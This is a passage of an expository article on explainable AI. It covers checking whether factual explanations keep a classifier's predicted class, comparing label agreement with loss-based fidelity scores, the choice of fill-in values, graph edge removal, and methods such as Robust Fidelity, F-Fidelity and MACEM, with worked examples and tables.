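# Checking that a factual explanation preserves a model's prediction: label agreement and loss-based similarity

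## What a factual explanation claims

A factual explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's decision about one case by showing an input, or part of an input, that the model is supposed to put in the same class. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. A factual explanation might show that the model also refuses a version of the application with less credit card debt. Such explanations come from explainable AI (XAI), a research field that tries to make the decisions of complex models understandable to people. Anyone who can run the model can partly test a factual explanation by feeding it back in and checking whether the model puts it in the same class.

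Researchers have two ways to test whether a factual explanation preserves a model's prediction. They can check whether the predicted class stays the same, or they can use a loss, a function that scores how far an output is from a target, to measure how much the model's output changes. The two tests can give different results, and a bad explanation can pass both.

### From input to predicted class

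A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse" for loans or the ten digits for handwriting. Most classifiers first compute a probability for every class, with the probabilities adding up to one, and then use a decision rule to turn them into a single predicted class. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example. A decision tree assigns one input the probabilities (0.94, 0.06) for classes 0 and 1, and the library returns class 0. Another input gets roughly (0.04, 0.96), and the library returns class 1.

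With two classes, the library by default predicts the positive class (here class 1) when its probability exceeds 0.5. With more than two, the usual rule picks the class with the highest probability. If $f_c(x)$ stands for the probability that the model gives to class $c$ on input $x$, the predicted class is

$$\hat{y}_x = \arg\max_c f_c(x).$$

Other rules are common. Doctors who screen for tumours would rather order an unnecessary test than miss a cancer, so they may want a "cancer" prediction at a probability far below 0.5. The same scikit-learn page shows an insurance classifier whose tuned cut-off is about 0.02. Tuning the cut-off changes the predicted classes but not the probabilities. Two systems can therefore produce identical probabilities and predict different classes, so a check on the predicted class has to apply the real system's rule.

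The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest class probabilities. It is 0.88 for (0.94, 0.06) and 0.02 for (0.51, 0.49). Under the highest-probability rule, a small margin means that a slight shift in the output can change the predicted class. The margin can't be interpreted this way under a tuned cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.02, an input whose positive class has probability 0.03 has a margin of 0.94, but lowering that probability by little more than 0.01 would change the predicted class.

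### One refused loan, two explanations

A counterfactual explanation, by contrast, is a changed input offered because the model gives it a *different* class. In *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) give both kinds of explanation for one decision, a decision tree's rejection of a loan application from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan records with 20 features each.

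The factual explanation is that the tree would still reject the application even if the applicant did not need a co-applicant and had less credit card debt. The counterfactual explanation is that the tree would accept it if the applicant had more money in the checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

A counterfactual explanation is more useful than a factual one to somebody who wants the loan. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a bank suggests that a refused applicant raise her account balance to $14,000 and reapply. European law also leans towards counterfactuals. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's press release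 on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

A factual explanation tells the applicant what the decision is based on, but gives them no such route. Here, the card debt and the co-applicant can both move to more ordinary values without changing the refusal, so the remaining features are enough to produce it. In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) distinguish factual reasoning, the search for what is *sufficient* for the prediction, from counterfactual reasoning, the search for what is *necessary*, in the sense that the prediction changes without it.

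### The forms it takes

The simplest factual explanation is a prototype, a real example used as a typical member of a class. A person who wants to know what a digit classifier treats as a 4 can look at a few prototypes of that class. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, describe this as explaining a prediction directly, through examples with the same prediction, and they use prototypes of each digit to test their measures. A prototype often explains a whole class rather than a single input. In that case, the only claim is that the model assigns the prototype to that class.

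Dhurandhar and colleagues define a pertinent positive for an input $x$ as the sparsest example $z$ that stays in the class of $x$ and has no value farther from a neutral "base" value than the corresponding value in $x$. That is, $|z_i - b_i| \le |x_i - b_i|$ for every feature $i$, where $b_i$ is the feature's base value. "Sparsest" means that as many features as possible are at their base values. The refused German Credit application without the co-applicant and with less card debt is an explanation of this kind.

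An explainer can also keep some of $x$ and discard the rest. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for the smallest sets of features in text, images and genomic data that lead a model to the same decision when every other value is missing. For a film review, such a set would be a few words. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) applies the same procedure to image classifiers, where the set is a scatter of pixels. For graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, the kept part is a subgraph. In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) define the task as finding the smallest subgraph on which the model makes the same prediction as on the whole graph.

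These definitions need the word "smallest" because the whole input always preserves its own prediction. Tan and colleagues mention this extreme case and also give a milder example. A model classifies a molecule as mutagenic, and the known cause is a nitrobenzene structure. The subgraph from factual reasoning covers that structure but also includes extra edges from other carbon rings, since the model still predicts "mutagenic" with those edges present. Counterfactual reasoning instead returns only three edges, which are enough to break the structure if removed but too few to show what it is.

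Semi-factuals explain a prediction by saying it would stay the same "even if" some feature were different. For example, a refused customer might be told that the answer would be the same even if she doubled her stated income (Aryal and Keane, 2023, *"Even if" Explanations*). The idea entered AI in 2004 as a form of *a fortiori* argument, in which a system justifies discharging a patient with a moderate temperature by citing a past patient who was discharged with a much higher one. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) formally defines a semi-factual as a new data point that has the same prediction as the original, differs from it on a key feature (ideally only one), stays close to it on all the others, and is plausible given the data.

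A good semi-factual changes the key feature as much as possible without changing the prediction. If a lender refuses an applicant a $70,000 loan and would still refuse a request for only $10,000, it evidently has some objection other than the amount, perhaps the credit score. Pertinent positives instead move as many features as possible towards neutral values.

The terminology is inconsistent. Aryal and Keane count semi-factuals as a special case of counterfactuals because they describe something contrary to fact. Classified by the model's output, which is what is tested here, semi-factuals belong with factual explanations. The graph literature uses "factual" more loosely. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj et al., 2022) applies it to feature-based explanations in general, and *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni et al., 2026) lists among factual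 methods several that give every feature or edge an importance score. A list of scores is not an input the model could classify, so it yields a factual explanation in the sense used here only once someone keeps the top-scoring features and proposes that they suffice.

### The shared claim and its two checks

All these forms have a claim in common. Let $x$ be the explained input, and let $z$ be the explanation input, the complete input that someone builds from the explanation and feeds to the model. A prototype already is a complete input, and so is a semi-factual. Seven words from a review need some treatment first. Either way, the claim is

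$$\hat{y}_z = \hat{y}_x.$$

Some definitions require more than one successful $z$. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), the kept features stay fixed while the others take values drawn from a distribution, and the predicted class must stay the same with high probability over those draws. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives a graded definition, in which the kept features are sufficient if the model's average output with those features fixed stays within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of its original output. So the literature already uses "the same prediction" to mean either the same class or a numerical output close to the original.

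In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. The group "Prediction Validity", which draws on 18 references, addresses what the review calls fidelity, the requirement that an explanation reflect the model's true reasoning. Most of the group's entry is about counterfactuals. Only one sentence covers factual explanations, for which the class should remain unchanged, and it gives two ways to verify this, label agreement and loss-based similarity.

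Label agreement is a binary measure of whether the model predicts the same class for $x$ and $z$. Over many cases, it gives the share that match. For this measure, the review cites Dhurandhar and colleagues, who report the percentage of their pertinent positives that the model assigns to the original's predicted class. Loss-based similarity measures how far the model's output on $z$ is from its prediction on $x$. For this, the review cites Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, who average a loss over the examples in an explanation.

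Both checks need only the model's outputs, so they work without access to its inner workings, although most losses require the probabilities as well as the class. The review reserves "Prediction Validity" for explanations that consist of examples. Tests on kept words or pixels belong to a much larger group, "Guided Perturbation Fidelity", with 75 references. The two groups differ more in the type of explanation than in the question they address, and the review lists Tan and colleagues under both.

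### The model's prediction and the true label

A factual explanation makes a claim about what the model predicts, whether or not the prediction is right. For example, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a decision tree to tell which of twelve copyists wrote a given part of the twelfth-century Avila Bible. The tree was right on only about 60% of test cases, and they chose to explain a case it had wrongly assigned to copyist 7. A factual explanation of that decision has to account for the answer "7", so one that led the tree to the correct copyist would have failed.

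Nerini and colleagues argue that a graph model may have learned patterns that differ from the labels people gave the data, and that explanations should reflect the model's behaviour. Checking an explanation against the model's own prediction also has the practical advantage of needing no labelled data.

Not every published score follows this rule. *GInX-Eval* (2023) sets out fidelity scores that use the true label $y_i$. To test whether an explanation $h(G_i)$ is enough on its own, one of them computes

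$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\,\mathbb{1}\big(f(G_i)=y_i\big)-\mathbb{1}\big(f(h(G_i))=y_i\big)\Big|,$$

where $f(G_i)$ is the model's prediction on graph $G_i$ and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A score of zero is the best possible. With two classes this comes to the same thing as counting changes of predicted class, because two wrong answers must be the same wrong answer. With three classes it does not. Suppose the true class is 1, the model puts the whole graph in class 2, and it puts the explanation in class 3. Both indicators are zero, their difference is zero, and the explanation gets a perfect score although the predicted class has changed. Label agreement, which compares the two predictions directly, would record a failure.

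Even with the right target, "the same prediction" can describe very different changes in the model's output. In the four invented cases below, each bracket lists the class probabilities in a fixed order, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

| Case | Model's output on x | Model's output on z |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.51, 0.49) |
| B | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) |
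| C | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.99, 0.01) |
| D | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | (0.70, 0.05, 0.25) |

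## Turning the explanation into an input the model can score

Every row of that table assumes that z is already an input the model can score. Prototypes, semi-factuals and pertinent positives can be used as they are, but a few kept words or pixels can't. Most classifiers need a value in every position, so whoever runs the check has to fill in the rest of x, and the choice of values can decide the result of both checks.

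### What to put in the gaps

A pertinent positive doesn't need a separate fill-in, because its features move towards base values. Dhurandhar and colleagues prefer that the user supply these values. If the user can't, their method uses the median for numerical features and the mode, the most common value, for categorical ones. The median resists outliers, and it is zero for a feature that is zero in most records, whereas the mean usually isn't. They argue for the mode because common values are the least informative. For example, most people in a set of health records don't have cancer, so "no cancer" is less informative than "cancer" and serves as the neutral value.

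Two reasonable fill-ins can still disagree. Take an invented lender whose model uses only card debt $d$ and yearly income $m$, both in thousands of dollars:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = 0.5\,d - 0.1\,m.$$

The model refuses an applicant when this probability exceeds 0.5. It refuses an applicant with a debt of 9 and an income of 30, and the explanation keeps only the debt. Incomes are skewed, with a median of 40 and a mean of 60.

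| Input | Debt | Income | P(refuse) | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 30 | 0.82 | refuse |
| z, median income | 9 | 40 | 0.62 | refuse |
| z, mean income | 9 | 60 | 0.18 | approve |
| z, zero income | 9 | 0 | 0.99 | refuse |

The explanation passes with the median and fails with the mean, although the model and the explanation are the same in both rows. Filling in zero is more misleading. The zero should stand for missing information, but the model treats it as a very low income, which is itself a reason to refuse, so the filled-in input gets a higher refusal probability than the real application.

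Images have the same problem, because a zero pixel is black. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that split a prediction among the features, calls the zero baseline a common default that is "often pathological" for this reason. The mean of the data falls within or near the range of real inputs, but it can still be highly atypical. Blurring keeps an image closer to real ones but leaves coarse shapes and colours in place. For text, the usual choices are to delete the other words, replace them with a mask token, or set their numerical representations to zero.

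Testers can also copy the missing values from real cases. In the lending example, the model refuses the loan if the copied income is below 45 and approves it if the income is above 45, so a single draw is weak evidence and testers usually average over many. Copied values can also conflict with the kept ones, as when a 22-year-old applicant is given someone else's retirement pension.

The choice of replacement matters in practice as well as in toy cases. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance, on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They ranked the methods with the Deletion metric, which replaces the most important pixels first and tracks how fast the model's score for the class falls. The ranking depended heavily on whether the pixels were replaced with noise, a constant, a local average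 or something else. They also proved that, even for a linear model, one group of methods gets the best possible score when pixels are replaced with zeros and a different group does when uniform noise is added.

### Cutting an edge or silencing it

For a graph, the tester can remove the edges outside the explanation. A graph neural network passes messages along edges, so the tester can remove an edge either by cutting it and letting the network recompute everything that depends on it, or by keeping it in the graph and setting its message to zero.

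Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, each weighted 1/3, and the explanation keeps one of them. Deleting the other two edges raises the kept message's weight to 1, while leaving the edges in place and setting their messages to zero keeps it at 1/3. The kept message therefore counts three times as much under the first method, even though the explanation is the same.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, proved that the two removal methods always agree for GIN, a type of network that adds up its messages without weighting them. The methods can disagree for GCN, which weights messages by the number of neighbours, and for GATv2, which weights them by learned attention. To measure the effect, they ranked edges by importance using each method, then scored both rankings under each method. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network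 (GCN or GATv2), the relative scores of the two rankings depended on the method used for scoring. In nine of those 10, each ranking did better under the method that had produced it.

Their scores come from removing the important edges, whereas testing a factual explanation requires removing all the others. The same ambiguity arises in both cases, and testing a small factual explanation removes far more edges.

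Some explainers, such as the widely used GNNExplainer, learn a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge instead of selecting edges. The tester can keep only the edges above some cut-off or feed in the whole graph with each edge's message scaled by its weight. A low-weight edge still carries part of its message, so the second option doesn't test whether the high-weight edges are enough by themselves. As with removal, the tester also has to choose whether to apply the weights before or after the network normalises its messages.

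### When the filled-in input is strange

Whichever fill-in is used, z may be off-distribution, meaning that it looks unlike the model's training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) explains why this undermines the check. A low error rate shows that a model is reliable on typical inputs, but not that it is reliable on an isolated fragment, which may never have appeared in training. For example, in MUTAG, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, the accepted cause of mutagenicity can be a nitro group, which has only two edges and looks unlike any ordinary molecule in the dataset.

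An idealised classifier illustrates the problem. It assigns class 1 to a graph if the graph contains a ring through all its nodes and is not unusually sparse. The ring is the perfect explanation, but it is a very sparse graph when fed to the classifier by itself, so the classifier assigns it to class 0 and the explanation fails.

The same thing seems to happen with a real molecule from MUTAG. The probability of its label fell by 0.627 when the researchers reduced the molecule to the accepted explanation, but rose by 0.030 when they reduced it to a deliberately wrong subgraph. With two classes, a fall of 0.627 has to change the predicted class, so the accepted explanation would fail a label agreement check and the wrong one would pass. The wrong one would also score better under a loss on the label's probability.

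Chemists supplied the accepted explanation in this case, but the network classified only 81% of test molecules correctly and may have relied on something else.

Masking pixels at random, without using an explanation, gives cleaner evidence. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) set random pixels to zero in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The accuracy of a ResNet, a standard image network, fell from 73.2% to 56.7% with 5% of the pixels masked, and to 41.8% with 10%. A factual explanation that keeps 10% of an image masks the other 90%. Accuracy fell less on text. When 10% of the words in sentences from film reviews were masked, the accuracy of an LSTM, an older kind of language network, fell from 82.5% to 79.8%.

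How much this matters depends on what the explanation is supposed to show. If the claim is only that the model puts z in the same class as x, a changed class refutes it, however unusual z is. Usually, though, people want to know whether the kept features were enough for the decision about x. In that case, a changed class may mean that the explanation left out something the model used, or that the model reacted to the blank space. A nonsense input also sometimes keeps its class, so an unchanged class doesn't prove that the kept features were enough.

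A gentler fill-in does not solve this. Picard and colleagues scored fill-ins on how much information they remove and how far they push an image from the data, and none of the usual ones did well on both. Filling the gap with a generative inpainting model had the same trade-off. For most of the fill-ins they checked, the network confidently assigned a class to an image made only of fill-in. They propose using a fill-in image computed for each network to produce zero activity in its second-to-last layer, which improves the trade-off.

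Picard and colleagues also tested Insertion, a metric that starts from pure fill-in and adds the most important pixels first, much as one would build z from a factual explanation. Its rankings hardly changed across 11 fill-ins, but this stability does not necessarily make the metric sound. Images far outside the data contributed 80% of the score, and the researchers think methods score well mainly by getting the image out of that region quickly.

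Recent work tends to report how unusual the altered inputs are separately from fidelity. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) includes fidelity scores for completeness but relies mainly on human annotations, because a poor score may only mean that the model generalises badly to altered graphs. For explanations that imitate a model with a simpler one, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) recommends separate diagnostics for fidelity and for the validity of the altered inputs, including the share that an anomaly detector flags. Separate diagnostics would also suit factual explanations.

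### Robust Fidelity: remove only a little

Zheng and colleagues' remedy for graphs, Robust Fidelity, leaves the model alone and makes the altered graph less strange. Let $E$ be the edges of the explanation and $R$ the rest of the graph $G$. The version that tests sufficiency runs as follows:

1. Draw a random share $\alpha$ of the edges in $R$ and add them to $E$. The researchers use $\alpha = 0.9$.
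2. Feed the resulting graph to the model and record the probability of the label $y$.
3. Repeat this $M$ times (50 by default) with new draws, and average.
4. Subtract the average from the probability for the whole graph:

$$\text{drop} = f_y(G) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_y(E \cup R_m),$$

where $R_m$ is the $m$-th draw. A small drop is good. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain check on the explanation alone, and with $\alpha = 1$ it compares the graph with itself and always gives zero. A companion score tests necessity by removing a random 10% of the explanation's edges from the whole graph.

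The score can separate good explanations from bad ones because random edge removal never affects $E$. Suppose a ring of five edges causes the prediction. If the explanation contains the whole ring, it stays intact in every draw. If the explanation contains none of the ring's edges, removing each edge independently with probability 0.1 breaks the ring in $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%, of draws, and the label's probability should fall in those draws.

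To test the score, the researchers started from known explanations in MUTAG and three synthetic datasets, then gradually removed correct edges and added irrelevant ones. They used a rank correlation to check whether the score got worse as the explanation moved away from the correct one, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal. For GCN, the correlation was between −0.28 and 0.82 with the plain sufficiency score and at least 0.99 on all four datasets with the robust version.

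For GIN it did as well on three datasets, but on the fourth, Tree-Grid, the correlation was −0.99, so the worst explanations got the best scores. The researchers suspect that GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, ordinary testing did not reveal the problem, since the network's test accuracy there was 97%.

On the earlier MUTAG molecule, the robust score correctly ranks the accepted explanation first, with a drop of 0.303 against 0.352 for the other. The gap is narrow, and even with the accepted explanation kept intact, removing a tenth of the other edges lowers the predicted probability a lot.

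Robust Fidelity uses only the model's outputs, but requires many of them. In the researchers' timings, it took about 4 to 17 times as long as the plain scores. For GCN on MUTAG, the time rose from 57 seconds to 302.

The larger drawback is that, with 90% of the other edges back in place, the score no longer measures whether the explanation is enough by itself, only whether the prediction survives small losses elsewhere. An explanation can therefore omit redundant causes without being penalized. For example, if a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, an explanation that contains neither still scores well, because independent draws damage both groups only about 4% of the time. Lowering $\alpha$ would make the test stricter, but the researchers found that the score then stops tracking the quality of the explanation. The method also still removes edges, so the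 choice between cutting and silencing them remains.

### F-Fidelity: prepare the model for gaps

The 2024 F-Fidelity paper identifies two problems with Robust Fidelity. Some models are unreliable even after small removals, and removing a fixed share of a large remainder can still remove a lot of the input. F-Fidelity changes both the model and the masking.

The tester first copies the model and fine-tunes the copy (trains it further) on training examples with a random share of their elements masked, up to a limit $\beta$ (10% by default). The masks are random, so they carry no information about any explanation. This is the main difference from RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), an older method that removes the features an explainer rates as important and retrains the model on the resulting inputs. In ROAR, the shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class.

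The scoring then stays within the range of masking that the copy has practised on. If an input has $n$ elements and the explanation keeps $s$ of them, the sufficiency score masks a random selection of

$$k = \min\big(\alpha(n-s),\ \beta n\big)$$

elements from the part left out, where $\alpha$ is now the share to remove, 0.5 by default. For an image of 1,000 pixels and an explanation of 200, half of the remainder would be 400 pixels, but the limit brings this down to 100. The other 700 stay visible. The tester averages over 50 such draws and reports how much less often the copy gives the correct label than it does on the unmasked inputs.

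Fine-tuning helps the copy handle missing parts of the input. With 10% of the pixels removed, the ResNet's accuracy was 41.8% before fine-tuning and 73.0% after.

Zheng and colleagues tested the scores by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations from established methods and checking whether each score ranked the noisier ones lower. The table shows the rank correlations for the sufficiency scores, which are the relevant ones for factual explanations. Each correlation covers explanations that keep from 5% to 95% of the input, and a value of 1 means a perfect ranking.

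| Data and model | Plain score | ROAR | Robust Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PAM, human movement sensors, LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler, machine fault sensors, LSTM | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| SST2, film-review sentences, LSTM | 1.00 | not run | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity's clear advantage here is on the boiler data. On photographs, it improved mostly on necessity, where −1 is perfect. For explanations from Grad-CAM, a common image method, the plain score got 0.81, Robust Fidelity 0.20 and F-Fidelity −0.60. For text, the researchers prefer simpler scores. They suggest first masking 5% and 10% of the input at random, then using F-Fidelity if accuracy drops sharply.

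The perfect correlations for photographs are surprising, given how badly the same ResNet handled missing pixels. One possible reason is that these tests rank sets of explanations by their average scores. If blank space affects all the sets about equally, the ranking stays correct even though many individual results are wrong. Picard and colleagues' finding about Insertion suggests another possible reason, which is that the better explanations merely make the image resemble the model's training data sooner. Neither remedy's correlations show how often it gives the right answer about a single explanation.

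F-Fidelity also requires training data and access to the model's weights, which an outsider querying a bank's system won't have. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fine-tuning took 2,925 seconds and scoring took about 550 seconds per explainer. Comparing two explainers took 4,026 seconds in total, compared with 7,378 for ROAR, which retrains the model for each explainer. Using 10 draws instead of 50 cuts the scoring time to about 180 seconds per explainer.

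The most serious drawback of F-Fidelity for checking a factual explanation is that it scores the fine-tuned copy, not the model that made the decision. Two models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions, and fine-tuning sometimes changes the accuracy too. The accuracy of a vision transformer, another type of image network, fell from 50.3% to 46.9% on unmasked photographs after fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues found that higher values of $\beta$ made the copy more robust but lowered its agreement with the original. A tester should at least confirm that the copy and the original predict the same class for x. Even then, a good score is direct evidence only about the copy, and it applies to the original only to the extent that the two models use the same features.

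## Checking whether the predicted class stays the same

Once z is a complete input, label agreement takes two runs of the model and one comparison. Over $n$ cases, the agreement rate is the share in which the classes match:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_{z_i}=\hat{y}_{x_i}\big).$$

The steps are:

1. Run the model on x and record the predicted class. The true label plays no part.
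2. Build z, with a fill-in chosen before seeing any results.
3. Run the same model on z and apply the same decision rule.
4. Score 1 if the two classes match and 0 if they don't, then average the scores over all cases.

If 170 of 200 explanations pass, the agreement rate is 0.85. When the fill-in values are drawn at random, the tester repeats steps 2 to 4 for each draw, so a single explanation is scored by the share of draws that pass instead of a yes or no. An outsider can run the check even on a system that returns only "approve" or "refuse".

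### Ties, cut-offs and many classes

Two classes can tie for the highest probability. This rarely happens with neural networks, but a decision tree may send z to a leaf with equal numbers of training cases from two classes, and a forest of 100 voting trees can split 50 to 50. Software commonly breaks a tie by returning whichever class comes first in its list, so the order of the classes determines whether the explanation passes. Counting ties separately keeps that order from affecting the result.

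The choice of cut-off matters more. The table below shows the results of the check for cases A to D, first under the highest-probability rule and then under a rule that predicts the second class whenever its probability exceeds 0.3.

| Case | Output on x | Output on z | Highest probability | Cut-off of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.51, 0.49) | pass | fail |
| B | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | fail | pass |
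| C | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.99, 0.01) | pass | fail |
| D | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | (0.70, 0.05, 0.25) | pass | not applicable |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 reverses the result in all three two-class cases. In case A, for example, the probability of the second class rises from 0.01 to 0.49, so the predicted class changes with a cut-off of 0.3 but not with 0.5.

With many classes, the check treats every change of class the same. An explanation fails whether it switches an image classifier's prediction from one breed of terrier to another or from a terrier to a truck. The check ignores changes below the top class, so case D passes although the second and third classes swap probabilities. Uneven classes can also inflate the agreement rate. If a model refuses 90% of applicants, using a single refused application as the explanation for everyone gives an agreement rate of 90%. This is one reason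 to compare the rate with that of a blank explanation.

### A search that enforces the class

Dhurandhar and colleagues call the agreement rate the "correct classification percentage", and they use it to evaluate MACEM, their method for finding pertinent positives. MACEM needs only the class probabilities that the model returns. Starting from x, it searches for the z that minimises

$$c\cdot\max\Big\{\max_{k\neq \hat{y}_x}\zeta_k(z)-\zeta_{\hat{y}_x}(z),\;-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\lVert z-b\rVert_1+\lVert z-b\rVert_2^2-\gamma\,p(z),$$

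while keeping every feature at least as close to its base value as it was in x. Here $\zeta_k(z)$ is the model's score for class $k$, for instance the logarithm of its probability, $b$ is the list of base values, and $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each term.

The first term, a hinge, keeps z in x's class. It equals the highest score among the other classes minus the score of x's class, so it falls as the lead of x's class grows. Once the lead reaches $\kappa$, the term stays at $-\kappa$. For example, if $\kappa$ is 0.1, the scores are natural logarithms of the probabilities, and x's class is listed first, an output of (0.45, 0.55) gives 0.20 and (0.51, 0.49) gives −0.04, while (0.60, 0.40) and (0.99, 0.01) both give −0.1. Raising the probability of x's class above about 0.525 does not lower the term further.

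The objective does reward sparsity. Its second term sums the absolute differences from the base values, which pushes many features all the way to those values, and its third sums the squared differences. The search will therefore often lower the model's confidence to make z sparser, so results like case A are likely. With $\kappa = 0$, even a tie would satisfy the hinge. The last term rewards realistic inputs, with $p(z)$ an estimate of how probable z is in the data, but the researchers removed it in their experiments by setting $\gamma$ to 0.

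MACEM has no access to the model's inner workings, so it estimates the best direction from the model's outputs at 50 random nearby points. It repeats this for 100 steps, or roughly 5,000 queries per explanation. Categorical features have no natural order, so the method arranges their values by frequency. For example, if the values A, B and C occur 11, 6 and 1 times, they are placed at 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 is the base value. The method rounds to the nearest of these positions before each query. Finally, it selects the sparsest candidate it has visited that satisfies the class condition.

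The researchers trained decision trees of at most five levels and forests of 100 trees on five public datasets. They used a random 75% of each dataset for training, explained the predictions on the rest, and averaged the results over 10 such splits. They compared MACEM with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around x and gives each feature a weight for or against the prediction. LIME doesn't produce pertinent positives, so the researchers built stand-ins by keeping the features with positive weights and setting those with negative weights to their base values. The last three columns show the agreement rates in per cent.

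| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes | MACEM, tree and forest | LIME stand-in, tree | LIME stand-in, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 100 | 96.0 | 89.6 |
| FICO (credit) | 10,459 | 24 | 2 | 100 | 91.45 | 46.47 |
| Sky Survey (astronomy) | 10,000 | 17 | 3 | 100 | 58.48 | 47.32 |
| Vertebral Column (health) | 310 | 6 | 3 | 100 | 33.33 | 91.02 |
| Olfaction (smell of molecules) | 476 | 4,869 | 2 | 100 | 79.22 | 74.19 |

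On FICO, the forest put more than half of the LIME stand-ins in the other class, although the same construction preserved the tree's prediction 91% of the time. On Vertebral Column, the tree's predictions changed instead. A prediction should get stronger when the features that count against it become neutral, so these failures suggest that LIME's simple model, which fits the classifier near x, often stops matching it once several features have moved to base values. LIME's weights could still be accurate near x, and the comparison is a little unfair because LIME gives users a list of weights rather than an input that should keep its class.

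MACEM's 100% is much less informative. The researchers describe it as a result of the design. The search rejects candidates in the wrong class and can always fall back on x itself, which satisfies every constraint, so a search that works properly will score 100% on any model and any data. The score is still worth computing, since a lower one would reveal a bug or a mismatch between the model in the search and the model in the test. But it can't rank methods that all enforce the class, and even a method that always returned x unchanged would get 100%.

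Other measurements in the same experiment did vary. The researchers compared MACEM's ranking of the features with a second ranking, based on the model's class probability after they reset top features to base values. For the forests, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73 on Olfaction but 0.20 on Vertebral Column, although label agreement was 100% on both. The researchers also showed a finance expert 50 explanations for the tree's decisions without saying which method produced them. The expert found 41 of MACEM's pertinent positives reasonable, compared with about 34 of LIME's stand-ins.

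The agreement rate is informative again when the test differs from the search. For example, a bank could search for explanations using the highest-probability rule and then test them with its tuned cut-off, or it could retrain the model and run last year's explanations through the new one. The rate would then measure the share of explanations that still preserve the predicted class after the change.

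### When the explanation is a training example

Some explainers return the training example most relevant to x. The explanation amounts to "this image is a cat because a similar image was also a cat". These explainers usually select by relevance, not by class, so the example's label may differ from the class predicted for x. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed the identical class test, which an explainer passes on a given case if the label of the most relevant training example equals the predicted class.

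The researchers ran the test on six datasets of images, text and tabular data, using logistic regression and neural networks. In each of 10 repetitions, they trained a model, drew 500 test cases, scored every training example for its relevance to each case, and counted how often the top example passed. They tried 14 measures of relevance, and the table gives average success rates for six of them. The last column shows results for a stricter test, which requires a match on a finer class.

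| Measure of relevance | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos (angle between gradients) | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Grad-Dot (dot product of gradients) | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |

A gradient here is a list of numbers that describes how training on an example would change the model's parameters. Influence functions use gradients to estimate how much the loss on x would rise if the example were left out of the training data. They did worse than comparing raw inputs, which ignores the model.

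The cause is the length of the gradients. Suppose that x has the gradient (1, 0), a training example of the same class has (0.9, 0.1), and one of another class has (2, 20). The dot product with x is 0.9 for the first example and 2 for the second, so a measure based on dot products selects the example from the wrong class. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths and gives 0.99 and 0.10, so it selects the first example. Influence functions are also dot products, after some rescaling. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training images with very large gradients appeared repeatedly, whatever the class of the image being explained.

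Grad-Cos has a further advantage, which makes its 0.996 a little less impressive. To compute the gradients, it uses the training example's label and the class predicted for x, so the quantities that the test compares are already part of the measure. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that it equals

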